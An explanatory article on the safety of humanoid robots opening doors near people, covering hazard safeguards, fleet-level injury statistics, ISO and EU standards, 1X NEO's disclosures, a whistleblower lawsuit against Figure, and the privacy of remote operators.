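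The 56% doesn't measure how reliably the robot opens doors, because none of the three chores involves a spring-loaded handle or a panel that pushes back while the robot is balancing in a narrow frame. Figure's robots have opened doors, for instance in *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, an earlier demonstration in which two humanoids reset a bedroom in under two minutes. To measure how often they succeed, Figure could add a door to the same 30-home test without changing the rules.

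## Deciding whether the robot may work near people

The 473 trials at the print-room door measure how often the robot completes a passage, but approval to work near people depends on how often it causes harm and how serious that harm is. A robot can pass every trial and still injure someone. Improving one measure can also worsen the other, since a robot that pushes harder gets through more stiff doors but hurts more of the people standing behind them.

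Results from places where people keep their distance are also weak evidence about what happens when someone walks up to the robot. In 2025 the humanoid Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 operating hours, according to Market Business News. That is good evidence that the robot can load parts, but BMW had put up additional safety barriers and partitions.

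### Five hazards at the print-room door

For each hazard, the table lists a safeguard and the evidence a site could reasonably ask for before approving the robot. It is a worked example and does not replace a risk assessment at the actual door.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|
| The panel hits someone behind it | A view of the corridor before unlatching, a limit of 0.25 m/s at the door's edge, and a stop when the door meets resistance | Trials with adult-sized and child-sized dummies, upright and crouching, with the peak force in each |
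| The hinge side crushes fingers | A cover strip over the gap on both sides of the door | Inspection of the strip, and force measurements with a test finger as the door opens and closes |
| The robot falls in the doorway | Nobody within 2 m during the passage, and a walking speed that allows an immediate stop | Falls per 1,000 complete passages, including some in which a machine jerks the door |
| The robot opens the wrong door | An electronic lock that releases only the door named in the permission | Trials with similar doors side by side and vague commands, counting the attempts that the lock blocked |
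| The robot leaves the door open | A latch sensor on the frame and an alarm after 30 seconds | Trials with a weak closer, an object in the frame and a disconnected sensor |

The hazards differ in the energy involved. A door panel of mass m whose outer edge moves at speed v has a kinetic energy of m·v²/6. For a 40-kilogram panel at 0.25 metres per second, that is about 0.4 joules. A 68-kilogram robot walking at the same speed has about 2 joules, and if it falls it can release up to 600. The speed limit therefore makes a blow from the panel much milder but does little about a fall. The limit also doesn't protect someone trapped between the panel and a wall, because a robot can press hard without moving.

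Several of the best safeguards are parts of the door. A cover strip protects fingers whatever the robot's software does, and a window in the panel lets the robot's camera see people behind the door. If the robot could trigger an electric opener by radio, it would not have to grasp or push the door, although it could still fall on its way through. A model that recognises unsafe commands is a useful addition, mainly to help keep the robot from opening the wrong door.

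### What a fleet adds

Harm that is too rare to appear in a pilot can happen regularly in a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each go through 40 doors a day, the fleet makes 40,000 passages a day. At one harmful contact per million passages, the robots would hurt someone every 25 days on average, or about 15 times a year.

Supporting a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3 million passages without harm, according to the zero-failure calculation used for reliability tests. A single robot would need 205 years to complete them. The table shows how much a larger fleet shortens that time, and how little evidence a month without an accident provides.

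| Robots | Time to reach 3 million passages | Harm rate that 30 days without harm supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.5 years | Below 1 in 4,000 |
| 100 | About 2 years | Below 1 in 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 75 days | Below 1 in 400,000 |

A fleet that gathers this evidence among people exposes them to the risk being measured. If the true rate is exactly one per million, the 3 million passages will include three harmful contacts on average, and the chance of none is only 5%. A plan that allows for one harmful contact needs about 4.7 million passages to support the same claim. Each software update also weakens the evidence gathered so far.

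The alternative is to break the harm down into parts that a team can test without hurting anyone:

harm per passage = chance that someone is in the way × chance that the robot misses them × chance that the contact then hurts them

Suppose someone is in the way in one passage out of 200, the robot misses one such person in 50, and one missed person in 100 gets hurt. Together, these rates give one harmful contact per million passages. The building's managers can count how often people stand behind the door. For the other two rates, 149 dummy trials without a miss and 299 undetected contacts without excessive force would each give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than assumed. These trials would take a few days, whereas testing the overall rate directly would take 3 million passages without a harmful contact.

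This shortcut is accurate only if the figures apply to everyone. A small child is harder to see and offers less resistance to the door, so both safeguards are weaker for the same person. Suppose 2% of the people behind the door are small children, and the robot misses one in five of them and hurts one in ten of those it misses. Children would then add two harmful contacts per million passages, raising the total to about three. The fleet would hurt someone about every eight days, even if the trials with adult-sized dummies gave accurate figures for adults.

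After approval, near misses give an earlier warning than injuries. If a robot has to stop because of a person once in 10,000 passages, the fleet of 1,000 will have four such events a day, enough to show within weeks whether an update has made things worse. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* describes this kind of logging for the company's four-legged robot, covering falls, collisions, distance walked and lost connections. Customers with the Enterprise version can switch off the reporting, so the company's totals may leave out some robots.

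The site also needs to define "harmful" before anyone counts harmful events. It might accept one bruise per million passages but not one broken finger, so it should set a separate limit for each level of injury.

### Which safety standards apply

ISO's existing standards classify robots mainly by where they work, but humanoids work in more than one of these settings. ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). It requires an emergency stop and a protective stop, but it does not apply to consumer products or to places open to the public. It also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so the finished installation has to be assessed separately.

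ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use, so it is the closest fit for a robot in the home. The 2014 edition is still current, but as of June 2026, ISO had a replacement in its approval phase. The replacement bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. It also gives more information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control functions that prevent harm.

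Neither standard was written specifically for machines that fall over when they lose power. ISO gave this gap as the reason for starting ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave this timetable at a conference reported in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The text was a committee draft in June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

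| Document | Covers | Status | A humanoid in a home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Published 2025 | No |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, personal and commercial | 2014 edition current, replacement in approval in June 2026 | Closest fit, but not specific to balancing robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 | No |
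| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft | Possibly, as a general basis |

The balancing-robot draft may cover more doors than its title suggests, because ISO uses "industrial environment" for any workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. An office with badge-controlled doors might therefore qualify, but a hospital entrance would not. A planned second part will deal with particular applications, and would be the place to address the hazards of a specific door.

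The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It therefore covers a robot that walks to a door on a goal-level command, but not one that an operator steers throughout. This is awkward for humanoids that switch between the two during a takeover, because they fit neither description neatly and the switch is one of the moments when a rule is most needed.

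ISO is also working on ISO 25874, which would set common requirements for service and industrial robots and could eventually reduce the gap between the two groups. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

A standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it. The standards database Genorma lists the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 under the EU's Machinery Directive. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces that directive from 20 January 2027. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation provides for a supervisor who can remotely stop and restart the machine or move it to a safe position.

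The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but those duties do not apply yet. One is that the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. For a humanoid halfway through a door, a protective stop fits that requirement much better than a power cut. Having legs does not by itself make a household robot high-risk under the law, however, so the duty may not cover it.

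### What 1X tells NEO's buyers

No standard is specific to home humanoids, so buyers depend heavily on what the maker discloses. On *NEO*, the product page for its household humanoid, 1X uses "Get the door" as its example of autonomy and "Laundry" as its example of Scheduled Expert Mode, its name for remote sessions with an employee. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that NEO would open doors for guests from the first day.

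Opening a door for a guest involves deciding whether to let that person in, as well as turning a handle. Neither document gives a success rate, lists the kinds of door NEO can open or explains how it checks for someone behind the door. Press trials don't provide this information either. According to Fortune (2025), NEO did none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal test autonomously. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that, with a person steering it, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

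The product page says the expert can "remotely supervise" NEO's actions, which suggests that the robot moves by itself while someone watches. SMARTmania describes direct control, with an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlling the robot's movements. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere in the world with a headset and the mobile app. A buyer therefore needs to know who is in control at each moment, since an owner steering remotely may be untrained and may have a poor connection.

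1X is trying to reduce the need for experts. In January 2026 it introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look, then turns the video into movement. SMARTmania reports that NEO opened sliding doors this way in demonstrations, calculating for 12 seconds for every five seconds of movement. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 17 metres in 12 seconds, so faster software would have to check the doorway while the robot moves.

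1X promises less in its legal documents than on its product page. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to domestic use and describe its specifications and performance data as a general illustration, not a warranty. They limit the company's liability under those terms to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. They don't mention autonomy or remote operation. The separate sale terms, which buyers see at the time of purchase, may mention them, so those terms are worth reading.

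Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the version of December 2025, state that Spot, a four-legged robot, is not intended for use in homes or near children. This doesn't mean that Spot is more dangerous than NEO, because the two companies are selling to different customers and NEO is aimed at homes.

### Impact figures and the lawsuit against Figure

NEO weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft outer body, which reduces some hazards. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, a fall releases up to about 265 joules, less than half as much as a fall by a 68-kilogram robot.

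1X also claims a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Engineers calculate this number from the acceleration of a dummy's head during an impact:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of any interval during the impact, and a is the average acceleration over that interval, in multiples of gravity. An average of 50 g for 14 milliseconds gives a score of 0.014 × 50^2.5, or about 247. Doubling the acceleration over the same time multiplies the score by 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

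The product page doesn't give the robot's speed in the test or the part of it that hit the dummy. These details matter because the robot's hands have a listed top speed of 8 metres per second. HIC measures only the risk of head injury, and the "pinch proof" claim on the same page concerns only NEO's own joints, so neither covers fingers caught in a door, including at the hinge.

A lawsuit against Figure, the maker of the BMW robot, also centres on impact tests. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

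Gruendel's complaint alleges that in internal tests Figure's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). That article gives the gash's depth as three quarters of an inch, while other reports give a quarter of an inch. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will refute his claims in court (Ngo, 2025).

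These are allegations by one side in an employment dispute, and they don't establish how dangerous the robot is. Even if the force figure is accurate, nobody could apply it to opening a door without knowing the robot's speed and posture and which part of it made contact. But the alleged malfunction matters to any buyer, because if a robot's motors can produce a dangerous force, a limit in the software that chooses its movements may fail along with that software. The buyer should ask whether a separate controller enforces the limit, and whether someone outside the company has tested it.

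### A stranger's view of the home

A remote operator can recognise things that the robot misses, but this means letting that person see inside the home. SMARTmania reports that NEO's operator sees the rooms through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level. The owner schedules each session and admits the operator by voice or phone, and the light rings on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected. According to BGR, the rings turn blue, and the operator can also hear through the robot's microphones.

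1X also promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Owners can refuse to have their data used to improve NEO, but the robot still sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers during autonomous work. 1X says it does not store this data there. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* reports that the company encrypts customer data and restricts access to it. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, calls the exchange of home data for a better product a "social contract".

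1X's general *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before NEO went on sale, covers the website and customer contacts but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its microphones or the experts. The promises about home data come from other material, such as the FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. TechRadar also quotes a lawyer on the limits of deleting data that a company has already used for training.

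Such promises have failed before. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train the company's AI. Some workers shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both companies involved said the sharing broke their contracts.

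A remote expert adds less safety than the loss of privacy might suggest. An expert who connects by appointment isn't watching when NEO answers the door at other times, and even a connected expert can't react quickly enough to prevent a fall or an impact. The expert can work out why the robot is stuck, notice that it has chosen the wrong door, or finish a chore. This help is useful, but a two-hour laundry session mostly produces clean laundry for the household and training data for the company.

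Blurring faces for privacy also stops the operator from identifying visitors, so the decision to let someone in should stay with the owner, who can look at an unblurred picture on a phone. Even if the robot is banned from entering the bedroom, its camera can still show the inside if someone opens the door while the robot is in the hall. A person behind a closed door can't see the coloured rings, and a first-time guest won't know what they mean.

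Guests may not have agreed to being recorded. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* shows one way to inform them, with a QR code on the robot that links to a list of what its sensors may capture, including video, sound and heat. A notice at the front door would inform guests before the robot's cameras record them.

An operator helping a robot with a stuck door rarely needs live video. If a home robot passes ten doors a day and needs help at 5% of them, it could send one still picture of the doorway every two days on average. An hour of live video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, plus sound. The robot could keep the last ten seconds of video in its own encrypted memory and overwrite them unless it detects a fall or a collision. Investigators would then have a record of an accident without anyone watching the household all day. Boston Dynamics similarly excludes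 images and audio from Spot's routine reports unless the customer deliberately sends them.

Remote access also creates a physical risk, because a stranger who takes over a humanoid might be able to unlock the front door from the inside. BGR mentions hacking as a concern even when a company has vetted its operators. During a remote session, the robot should not open outside doors unless the owner confirms it on a separate device. The owner also needs a way to end the session that works even if the robot doesn't respond to commands, such as a physical switch that disconnects its radio while its balance controller keeps running.
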